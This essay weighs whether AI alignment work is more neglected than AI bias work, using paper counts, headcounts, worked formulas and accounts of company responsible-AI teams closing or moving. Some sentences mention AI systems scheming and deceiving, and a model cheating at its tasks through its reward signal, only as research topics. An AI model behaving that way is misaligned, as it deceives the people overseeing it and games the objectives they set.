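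The post proposes looking for causes that others neglect because their values differ from yours. 80,000 Hours largely agrees. It thinks society undervalues future generations and so neglects work on their behalf for a bad reason. In alignment, the reason for the low headcount matters as much as the headcount. If machine-learning researchers stayed away because they cared little about the distant future, the field is an opportunity for someone who does care. If they stayed away because they couldn't see how to make progress, the low headcount is partly a warning that progress is hard.

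*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that it is a very strong claim to say one problem is a hundred times more tractable than another. The claim implies that the easier problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the harder problem. But a tenfold difference in tractability is enough to cancel the tenfold lead in the example.

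### A person's own skills

The formula treats people as interchangeable, which they aren't. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone brilliant in one field may be ordinary in another. The essay concludes that one should compare person-cause pairs, because fit can matter far more than diminishing returns.

Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that the framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. 80,000 Hours also says that top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. This is a good answer, but it implies that a fairness specialist who is more than ten times as productive in bias work as in alignment should stay in bias work, even with the staffing gap in the example. So headcounts are most useful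 to people who haven't specialised yet, such as students.

Safety teams hire people for alignment skills, so their existing staff will usually be better suited to alignment than to bias work. But that is the separate argument about the division of labour.

Neglectedness also depends on whether one counts money or people. Feng suggests that AI safety may have enough money but too few qualified researchers. Money can move quickly between fields, but people take years to train. 80,000 Hours scores a problem by whichever input makes it look most crowded, so a field with a lot of money but few people counts as crowded. Feng's approach and that of 80,000 Hours could rank bias and alignment in opposite orders.

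### Staff who haven't arrived yet

Someone who retrains today will join the field in a few years, when its size may have changed. Suppose the number of alignment researchers in the example doubles every year from 30, while the number working on bias stays at 300. After two years there are 120 people in alignment, and a newcomer there adds only 2.5 times as much as a newcomer to bias. Before the end of the fourth year, alignment is the more crowded field.

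80,000 Hours admits it has no general way to handle this. It avoids extremely high neglectedness scores and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that most research will probably happen eventually, so the value of doing it now lies in how much sooner the results arrive.

Growth doesn't always weaken the case for joining early. Feng notes that an early investment in an obscure field can draw in other donors, which adds to its effect. The first few alignment researchers may have done good this way, by making the field respectable. The next recruit to a field that is already growing fast has less of this influence.

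People who make the neglectedness argument also usually count only current staff, but Cotton-Barratt's R is all the effort a field has ever received. A field that has had a hundred people for ten years has used 1,000 person-years, and a field that has had a hundred people for one year has used 100. Both have the same number of current staff, but the younger field probably has far more easy problems left.

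### Work that counts in part

People outside a field often contribute to it without meaning to. Most progress against ageing has probably come from ordinary biomedical research. Similarly, engineers who make chatbots follow instructions more reliably are doing some alignment work, and lawyers who sue employers for discrimination are helping to address biased hiring software.

Counting this help can change the answer a good deal. If 200 engineers each contribute a quarter as much to alignment as a full-time researcher, the 30 people in the example become the equivalent of 80, and alignment's lead over bias in neglectedness falls from tenfold to less than fourfold. But if counting outside help also raises the bias total from 300 to 800, the lead returns to tenfold. The comparison changes only when outsiders help one field proportionally more than the other.

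80,000 Hours usually counts only people who are deliberately working on the problem. It accounts for other people's work under solvability, because doubling the dedicated staff will solve less if outsiders have already tried many of the promising ideas. One can also count outsiders at a discount, as long as one does so for both neglectedness and solvability. Either method is sound in principle, but mixing them can mislead. For instance, counting everyone who touches on fairness but only full-time alignment researchers would make alignment look more neglected than it is.

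### Who is choosing

Even with perfect figures, S/R is a guide for someone who wants to do the most good, can work on anything and has no special connection to any of the problems.

This person is impartial and counts a unit of good the same whoever receives it, though 80,000 Hours invites people with different values to define scale differently. In its ranking guide, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people might feel special obligations to their own country, but then discusses how much further the same resources go among the world's poorest. A reader who thinks such obligations are strong could accept all the figures and still reasonably choose to work on problems in their own country.

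The person in this calculation is also free to move between problems, like a student choosing a career. An employee has a job description, and a company has many employees to place at once. 80,000 Hours says that a large group of people working together should probably spread out over several problems, with each person going where they have an advantage over the others. Good career advice for one person can therefore be a bad way for a department to assign its staff.

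Finally, the calculation leaves out whether the person working on a problem caused it. The ranking guide by 80,000 Hours uses the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child cuts a foot on it a hundred years later, to show that the delay doesn't make the injury matter less. A company that releases a biased model is in some ways like the person who left the glass. But S/R has no term for who left it, so picking it up has the same value whether you dropped it or are just walking past. If enough volunteers are already clearing the forest, the person who dropped the glass would do more good by going somewhere else.

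## How well staffed bias work and safety work have been

The neglectedness argument depends on the premise that many people work on bias and few work on alignment. Nobody seems to have counted the people in either field, and the nearest substitute is a count of conference papers. That count supports the premise for 2020. By 2025, safety and ethics researchers were publishing about the same number of papers, and there were more papers on safety than on bias alone.

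### Six years of conference papers

Silva worked with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning or AI in general, three cover language technology and three cover AI ethics. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained.

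Language models sorted the papers using only titles and abstracts. In the first stage, a model put every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics for unclear cases. It classed 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions rated how central safety or ethics was to each of these papers and removed those where it was a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

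Silva defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Silva counted papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. The neglectedness argument relies on a similar division, so Silva's count is a fair test of it.

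In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers. In 2025 they accepted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Most of the growth in safety came after 2023, with the number of papers rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, but ethics still rose from 4.6% of accepted papers to 6.0%, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

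### How far to trust the sorting

Silva had a second model, from a different developer, repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage, which decided whether to keep a paper, and on 85% in the second, which judged whether the concern was central enough. About 77% of papers pass the second test, so two models would often agree on it by chance. A standard correction for chance gives 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a level statisticians usually call moderate.

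One of the researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. The researcher sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases from the second stage, but in only 12 of 30 from the first. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the original model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. This check would miss papers that both models got wrong.

Errors of this size can't explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282, but they could easily explain the 69-paper gap between 1,282 and 1,213. It is safer to say that the two fields were level in 2025 than that safety had overtaken ethics.

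A project posted on an effective altruist forum extends the series into 2026. Its team classified papers from three large machine-learning conferences and found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 they found 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before the largest of the three had taken place. The project isn't fully independent confirmation of Silva's results, because its team used almost the same four classes and a model from the same family.

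### The counts in the S/R rule

The table applies the S/R rule to these counts, using papers per year as a stand-in for R. If S is the same for both fields, the advantage of joining safety is the size of the other field divided by the size of safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Advantage of safety over all ethics | Advantage of safety over fairness research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
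| 2020 | 34 | 318 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | about 1,080 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 160 | about 690 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 580 | about 930 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Silva gives the number of ethics papers for the first and last years and for the whole period. The middle rows are estimates that divide the remaining 2,695 ethics papers among those years in proportion to the size of the conferences. The last column relies on Silva's finding that papers on fairness and discrimination stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout. Many of the rest are about privacy (23%), misinformation, copyright or regulation.

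The argument about bias depends on the last column. In 2020, bias research was nearly four times as crowded as alignment. By 2024, alignment was no longer the less crowded field, and in 2025 fairness was less than half the size of safety. If alignment is ten times as large a problem as bias, it would still have had an advantage of about 4 to 1 in 2025, but only because of its scale, since crowding now favors bias work.

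Even the ninefold gap of 2020 is one that 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

Safety looks more neglected on Cotton-Barratt's cumulative measure of effort, because its growth is so recent. Over the six years, ethics had 1.9 times as many papers as safety. But safety still had more papers than fairness and discrimination, with 2,182 to 1,778. Both totals leave out work from before 2020, when fairness was already an established field, and including it would strengthen the neglectedness argument somewhat.

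### Crowded fields with empty corners

Critch expected interpretability to be far less neglected by 2030, and it is already the largest area of safety research in Silva's count, with 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out how to make it misbehave, has 422, and alignment training has 398. These three areas make up 72% of the safety papers.

Over six years, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about the topics people usually have in mind when they worry about catastrophe. Of these, 14 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 about AI control and 1 about biological risk. The forum project's longer series has 101 such papers out of 2,328, still only about 4%.

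A defender of the neglectedness argument can concede that "safety" is no longer neglected and still say that a safety team should work on control and dangerous capabilities, because fairness has over 60 times as many papers as those topics. This is the strongest version of the staffing claim that the data support, but it has two problems.

First, a small part of a field also has only a small part of the field's scale. If those four topics hold a tenth of the value of all alignment and catastrophic-risk work, and that work as a whole equals bias in scale, the advantage falls from about 63 to 1 to about 6 to 1. People can reasonably argue that the share is much higher than a tenth, but they have to make that argument, and it is about scale.

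Conference papers are also a poor measure of this kind of work, because Silva's count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Much of the testing for dangerous capabilities ends up in reports from companies, governments and nonprofits. A 2025 list of safety organisations shows about 100 staff at three bodies that specialise in evaluating AI systems: the British government's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. The area is still small, but more people work in it than the 11 conference papers suggest.

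Some topics in bias research are understudied too. Silva found only 67 papers in six years whose main subject was auditing algorithms for bias, and 18 on anti-discrimination and rights law. Race was a central or substantial topic in 254 papers, but only 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities, which Silva regards as a lower bound. Just 16 of those 77 dealt with how AI systems distribute things like jobs and loans. If understudied topics justify adding staff in safety, they also justify it in fairness.

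### A wider definition of safety

Roytburg and Miller also counted papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. On these figures the fields were almost equal in size over the whole period, whereas Silva found nearly twice as much ethics as safety.

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers, including some workshop papers and demonstrations. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but were about something else. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search terms alone caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers but also let through many unrelated ones, so the second step was necessary.

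Most of the difference from Silva comes from what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller included robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working under unfamiliar conditions, and all research on explaining what AI systems do. Silva put most of that work in the separate reliability class. Among the 4,317 papers Silva matched across both collections, Silva classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety. Silva classified another 31% of their safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, often because those papers used a word like "safe" in another technical sense.

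People broadly agree on what counts as ethics research but disagree about what counts as safety research, and the definition of safety can decide whether it looks neglected. Under the wide definition, safety has probably not been neglected relative to ethics at any point since 2020, or at least not by much. Under the narrow one, it was badly outnumbered until about 2023. Someone who uses the wide definition to show how much safety matters and the narrow one to show how few people work on it is making claims about two different bodies of work.

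Roytburg and Miller's totals also leave out the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because those papers had not yet entered the official records. In Silva's collection, 43% of the 2025 papers came from those two conferences. Since 2025 had by far the most safety papers of any year, the totals must miss a good part of the recent growth.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a still wider definition of AI safety research, which covers work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. A study of a hiring system that turns away qualified Black applicants would arguably count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simpler account, under which AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue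 that this account conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under it, bias research would be part of safety, and it would make no sense to ask which of the two had more people.

### Counting people

The number of papers in a field doesn't measure how many people work in it, because one person may write five in a year while a company team may write none. The early case for working on alignment rested on very low headcounts. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

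A contributor to an effective altruist forum has since made the most detailed list of safety organisations, with an estimate of each one's full-time staff. The contributor estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy in 2022. The estimates for 2025 were about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. If S stayed the same, the doubling of technical staff over those three years would have halved the value of adding one more technical researcher.

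These numbers are rough, and readers of the list found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 staff, said it had about 18 and that the list left out Chinese groups. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. The list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are known largely for work on the present-day effects of AI, so a headcount meant to show how few people work on safety includes some who belong on the bias side of the comparison.

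80,000 Hours now gives two figures. Its ranking of problems gives the estimate of about 1,000 people, while *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives "only a few thousand people" for the most important challenges from AI, a broader category that includes the danger of someone using AI to seize power.

Nobody appears to have published a headcount of bias researchers made in the same way. The closest thing is a count of authors that Roytburg and Miller produced as a by-product of their work. Among people with at least two papers in their collection, 1,233 wrote only on safety, 1,003 wrote only on ethics and 2,328 wrote on a mixture. Including people with a single paper, the totals were 9,634 for safety and 7,264 for ethics. These figures use the wide definition of safety, and many of the authors are students or co-authors who spend most of their time on other things. Still, this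 is the only count of people that treats both fields alike, and ethics is the smaller field in it.

The gap between 9,634 authors and about 600 full-time technical staff shows how much depends on counting both fields in the same way.

### Counting money

The published spending figures are older and rougher. Seb Farquhar's 2018 tally of spending on AI safety came to $9.09 million. It left out people who worked on related topics, such as auditing and transparency, for reasons other than safety. In 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated the total at less than $50 million a year, including work on catastrophic biological risks.

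Neither figure is much use for 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a matching one for fairness. The forum project offers a small clue. Its team searched the acknowledgements of safety papers for funders and found Open Philanthropy, the largest funder connected with effective altruism, in 120 of them and no other philanthropic funder in more than 10. Most safety papers therefore seem to rely on other money, such as university budgets, government grants and company payrolls. Those sources also pay for fairness research, and dividing their money between the two fields would take a great deal of work.

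### Academics who weren't in the count

Some people doubted the low headcounts before the number of conference papers rose sharply. In 2020, Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the early estimates missed academics who were not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe but whose research helped anyway. Robustness research is an example, since any developer wants a system that noise can't break.

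Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then asked what share of their work was relevant to the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. Some of them work on short-term safety, some of the research on making systems more capable overlaps with short-term safety, and part of both carries over to the long-term problem. Leech assumed that a unit of this adjacent work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem.

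As an invented example, suppose there are 90,000 academics, that 2% of their work is on short-term safety and 90% on capabilities, and that 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with safety. Then 6.5% of all their work is related to short-term safety. If a fifth of that carries over to the long-term problem, the result is the work of 1,170 people, which the 80% discount reduces to the equivalent of 234. If only 2% carries over, the result after the discount is 23. By one of the lists Leech cites, about 110 researchers published on AI safety in 2019, most of them connected with effective altruism.

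How well staffed safety work has been therefore depends on whether work on today's systems helps to control future ones. Leech had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular estimates. One commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on something else rarely help with its core problems. The commenter guessed that the dedicated safety community had produced about 70% of the valuable work, which would make Leech's 80% discount far too small. The commenter also noted that Leech's nine examples of academic contributions spanned two decades, and named two from the dedicated community in a single year that seemed more significant.

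Others said that every problem gets help from people working on other things. Nobody would say that animal welfare is well staffed because universities employ many zoologists. This reply is fair as long as outsiders help alignment and fairness about equally. Leech's list of academic fields relevant to alignment includes parts of algorithmic fairness, so some bias researchers would count towards both totals.

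Leech did not think any of this made alignment a low priority, because the field was still very small beside the effort to make AI more capable. But the post predicted that academics might one day do far more safety work than the effective altruists. That has largely happened, at least by number of papers. In 2019 the forum project's team could connect 5 of 9 safety papers to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 they could connect 150 of the 954 whose full text they obtained. They estimate they missed about a tenth of the connections, which would not change the result much.

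The commenter's objection also applies to these new papers. Many may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and the forum team admits that some are only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. Discounting them for that reason would mean also discounting fairness papers that don't reduce bias in a system people use. Silva found that about 5% of ethics papers drew on deployed systems and about 5% on audits, compared with less than 1% each for safety papers.

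### Using the test against alignment

Some effective altruists now use neglectedness to argue for working on problems other than alignment. One writer considered what would happen if AI compressed centuries of technological progress into a few years. Governments would have to decide quickly what rights to give digital minds, who controls an automated army and how to divide the resources of space. The writer judged this subject to be about as important as alignment, not dramatically less tractable and "currently much more neglected". Under the usual method of multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness, one more person would then do more good there than in alignment.

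People use the same reasoning to argue about which kind of alignment research to fund. A commenter on Leech's post, who was working to deploy AI in hospital radiology, complained that effective altruist funders were supporting alignment research on current kinds of system. The commenter thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to do this work, while theoretical work on the nature of agents had lost out. Silva's figures partly support this. Theoretical work of this kind fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of these papers rose from 6 to about 8, but their share fell because the rest of the field grew enormously.

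## Neglect inside one company and neglect in the field

The first main objection to the neglectedness argument is that counts of papers and researchers describe a whole field, but a safety team hires for one company, and most fairness researchers don't work there. A thousand academics can show that a company's model rejects too many applicants with Hispanic names, but they can't retrain it. If the repair has to happen inside the company, the relevant number is how many people work on it there, which may be only two.

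### What insiders and outsiders can each do

When a company keeps its model private, some jobs are open only to its own staff.

- They choose the training data, and can add or remove material if the model treats a group badly.
- They set the reward signal, the score that the model learns to maximise in the later stages of training. If the people or programs doing the scoring prefer answers that favour one group, the model learns that preference.
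- They can delay or stop a release. Outsiders usually first see a model when the public does, unless the company invites them in earlier.
- They can read the usage logs, which record what customers ask the model and what it answers.

Research on hiring shows the limits of what outsiders can study. Gao and colleagues suspected that the later stages of training had reversed the racial gap in screening decisions, but they could see only the model's answers. Someone at one of the companies could have compared copies of the model saved before and after each stage. An and colleagues found that results change with the wording of the prompt, so the bias that matters in practice is the bias under the prompts employers use. For employers who use the company's own service, those prompts are in its logs.

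Outsiders do other things better, such as publishing embarrassing results without asking permission and testing rival companies' models side by side, as Gao and colleagues did with fourteen. Employees who spell out a risk may create legal trouble for their company if the document later surfaces in a lawsuit, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Outsiders are also better placed to do fieldwork with the people affected. A biased screening tool does its damage at the employer's end, so somebody has to talk to applicants and recruiters to find out what happened after the model rejected an applicant.

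The objection is weaker for companies that publish their models' weights (the internal settings that training produces), because anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy. But retraining a copy doesn't change the version in the company's own products, or the copies that other firms have already installed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 2 people working on bias and 20 on alignment, while 1,000 people outside it work on bias and 100 on alignment. Suppose also that the two problems are equally large and equally solvable, with S = 1 for both. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on how work inside and outside the company combines.

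Insiders and outsiders might be substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other. Then everyone counts the same, and the logarithmic rule applies to the total. One more insider adds 1/120 on alignment and 1/1,002 on bias, so the company gets about 8 times more from the alignment hire. The neglectedness argument implicitly depends on insiders and outsiders being substitutes when it goes from a claim about the field to a claim about one company.

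Insiders and outsiders might instead be complements, each needing the other to be useful. A simple model with equal weights defines effective staff as the square root of insiders times outsiders, so with no insiders it is zero however many outsiders there are. The value of the work is the logarithm of effective staff, or 0.5 × ln(insiders) + 0.5 × ln(outsiders). One more insider then adds about 0.5 divided by the number of insiders, and the number of outsiders doesn't affect this gain.

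| | Bias | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2 | 20 |
| Outsiders | 1,000 | 100 |
| Value of one more insider, if substitutes | 1/1,002 ≈ 0.001 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 |
| Value of one more insider, if complements | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 0.5/20 = 0.025 |
| Value of one more outsider, if complements | 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 | 0.5/100 = 0.005 |

If insiders and outsiders are complements, the company gets about 10 times as much from another bias hire as from another alignment hire. (That estimate is rough with only two insiders, and the exact figure is a little over 8.) The effective staff is about 45 in both fields, the square root of 2 × 1,000 for bias and of 20 × 100 for alignment, so by this measure the two problems are equally neglected. But bias is short of insiders and alignment is short of outsiders, so under the same formula a student who wants a university career adds more in alignment, while the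 company gains more by hiring for bias.

The truth could lie between the two cases, which can be modeled by treating outsiders as weaker substitutes for insiders. If an outsider does a fiftieth as much for the company's model as an insider, the bias total is 2 + 20 = 22 and the alignment total is 20 + 2 = 22, so another insider adds the same to each. If outsiders do more than that, alignment is still the better place for the next hire. A fiftieth is very little, roughly a year of an outsider's work saving an insider one week. The objection therefore requires that some steps in the repair can't be replaced by any amount of outside work, not just that outsiders are less effective at fixing a company's model.

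Choosing the data, setting the reward and delaying a release look like steps of that kind. A published test or a better training method makes them easier, but somebody at the company still has to do them. So outside work seems more like a complement to the company's own work in the last stage, when someone changes the model, and may be more like a substitute in the research before it. How much of bias work belongs to that last stage is an open question that the example can't settle.

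The tenfold advantage of a bias hire also depends on bias and alignment being equally large problems. If alignment is ten times as large, the advantage disappears, and the company's 20 to 2 split is about right.

### A team's remit and a company's remit

A defender of narrow safety teams can accept this calculation and reply that it applies to the company as a whole. If 2 people working on bias is too few, the company should hire more, but it can put them on a different team. The safety team can ignore bias as long as that other team is working on it.

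This is a good reply, and it describes how most large organisations work. But it changes the original reason. The safety team now leaves bias alone because other people in the company work on it, regardless of how many fairness researchers there are in universities. That is true only of some companies, those where such colleagues exist and can get a model changed.

The clearest public example of this division is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, test it hard, and then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread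 over the four years.

OpenAI recruited for its superintelligence alignment team by appealing to importance and tractability, two of the effective altruists' three tests. It described the problem as one of the most important unsolved technical problems, and as tractable for machine-learning researchers who hadn't worked on it before. OpenAI said the new team added to its existing work on the safety of current models and on other risks, including misuse, disinformation, and bias and discrimination. It also said it was working with experts from other disciplines on related social questions.

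OpenAI gave no team name, leader, budget or share of computing power for the bias work. The Decoder's *Superalignment*, a news report on the launch, described the same division of work and mentioned growing criticism that talk of extinction distracts from the present dangers of AI. Readers with that worry could not tell from the announcement how many people worked on bias.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. The bias work over the same months is much harder to trace, because OpenAI had made no promises about it that were specific enough to check.

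OpenAI has since broken up another team with a public mandate. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Early in 2026, OpenAI moved all seven members elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". This wasn't a bias team either. But if named teams with well-known leaders can be disbanded this quickly, a safety team shouldn't assume that colleagues it has never met are still working on bias.

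### Teams that closed or moved

Other companies had named teams for this sort of work, usually under the label "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. Several of these teams closed or changed hands between 2021 and 2026.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. In a recorded meeting after the first cut, John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was "evolving" because more of the work would now be done within individual product teams.

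Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for putting its principles into practice. Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks after the closure. So the reply that other teams do this work was partly true at Microsoft. But former staff said their job had been to show product teams what the rules meant for a particular design. One recalled people reading the principles and saying, "I don't know how this applies." Product teams lost that help when the team closed.

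The team's last large project shows that insiders can warn about problems before release but may not get them fixed. Its members warned before release that Bing Image Creator, an image tool built on an OpenAI model, could imitate living artists so well that the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They suggested blocking prompts that contained a living artist's name. Employees say that Microsoft didn't do this, while Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. The issue was artists' livelihoods and had little to do with bias, but outsiders couldn't have raised it until the launch, and a warning about a biased model would have reached the same managers.

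Meta's case is closer to the subject. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reported that the company's Responsible AI team, which aimed to reduce bias in its models, was being attached to a department making tools for nonprofits. Meta's chief technology officer had complained that the old structure made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications. In September 2022 Meta disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team, which considered the downsides of its products. Taylor (2022) noted in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that a vice president had been promoting that team only a year earlier. In November 2023 Meta dispersed the Responsible AI team as well, moving most members to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure (Reuters, 2023).

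Meta's 2023 change was only partly a cut, because its staff kept their jobs and the company said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. By the logic of the worked example, this could even be an improvement. If the shortage is of people who can change the model, a fairness specialist who sits with the engineers training it is more useful than one in a department for nonprofits. The risk is that the specialist now reports to a manager whose main task is shipping the model, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the specialist's time still goes to bias work.

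Google founded a Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes a group with experts in human rights and racial justice who worked with product teams to check for fair outcomes. In February 2021, after the departure of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to steady the groups. By March 2024, Google had moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation team into Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of its products, according to a company statement that Albergotti reported.

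A month later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the responsible AI teams in the company's research division would join Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Meta gave the same reason, which is sensible if insiders matter because of what they have access to.

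In the late summer of 2026 Google did nearly the opposite. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added that they worried about losing access. It is too early to tell whether they were right, and a headcount wouldn't settle the question because the move itself doesn't change the team's size.

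Together, these cases weaken the reply about other teams but don't refute it. Most of the companies kept someone on responsible AI in some form, but they rarely kept a stable group that an outsider, or a colleague on the safety team, could identify as dealing with bias.

### Whether the other teams have power

Even a team that survives may have little effect. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had a background in responsible AI. One of the other four, a director at a large technology company whom they call Siva, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He thought no small team could audit every product, and he trusted the company's ordinary launch reviews. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

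Siva's company had everything the complements version of the example requires. Outsiders had found problems and a fairness team existed, yet he saw no reason to bring the two together. Other interviewees explained how this happens. Product managers control the time and money, and they care most about the launch date. Many teams asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when they could change little. Staff earned promotions through measures such as revenue or monthly users, and there was no agreed measure of fairness. When one interviewee offered engineers a toolkit that measured how well a model worked for different groups, they asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer.

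Reorganisations made it worse, because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done. An intern had three managers in three months. A man Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the ethics work at his company and then left it. He expected to be the one who had to tell a team to pull its product just before launch, with no protection if he did.

Some interviewees did get results by joining projects early, finding allies, and talking about product quality. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, because everybody can support making a better product. But their success depended on who happened to be on the other team.

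Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their study, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the people who agreed may not be typical. They observed the field in 2022, before the chatbot boom had reshaped these companies. The study covers responsible AI in general, so it can't show how often a fairness team in particular gets its way.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that went unimplemented. An auditor who was ignored once would count toward that figure, so it isn't the share of recommendations that companies ignore. The survey does support the view that finding a problem from outside a company and fixing it from inside are different jobs.

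This evidence weakens a safety team's case for relying on the company's bias team if that team can't change anything. It also weakens the claim that the company's next bias hire is worth 0.25, because a third person without authority may achieve as little as the first two. Giving the existing two the right to see a model early and delay its launch might do more than hiring four others. Stanford HAI (2023), in a policy brief based on the same interviews, suggests that government regulation could give company leaders a reason to take ethics staff seriously. Frontier safety frameworks already give safety teams this kind of backing, but most leave out discrimination, so bias staff have to rely on persuasion where the safety team can sometimes make demands under a written policy.

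### Alignment needs insiders too

The best counter to the objection is that all of it also applies to alignment. Outsiders can't change a company's reward signal, whether to stop a model from cheating at its tasks or to stop it from favouring some applicants. OpenAI's plan for Superalignment included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them. That takes access to the training process and a lot of computing power, which most universities lack. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that the team Google moved to global affairs also assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Any loss of access would therefore also hurt work on preventing catastrophes.

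This means the equal weights in the worked example may be wrong. Suppose inside work has a weight of 0.9 for alignment and still 0.5 for bias. Another alignment insider then adds 0.9/20 = 0.045, while another bias insider still adds 0.25, more than five times as much. The two hires would add the same amount only if inside work mattered ten times more for alignment than for bias. Few people would claim a difference that large, since work on both problems ends with someone at the company changing a model.

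Alignment researchers might reply that their results also help other companies. OpenAI said it planned to share its work widely and help align other companies' models, whereas retraining one company's chatbot to treat applicants fairly does little for its rivals' chatbots. But sharing also means that more people are working on each company's problem. Suppose five companies each have 20 alignment insiders and share everything. Each company then benefits from the work of 100 insiders, and one more adds 0.5/100 = 0.005 at each company, or 0.025 across all five, exactly as much as before.

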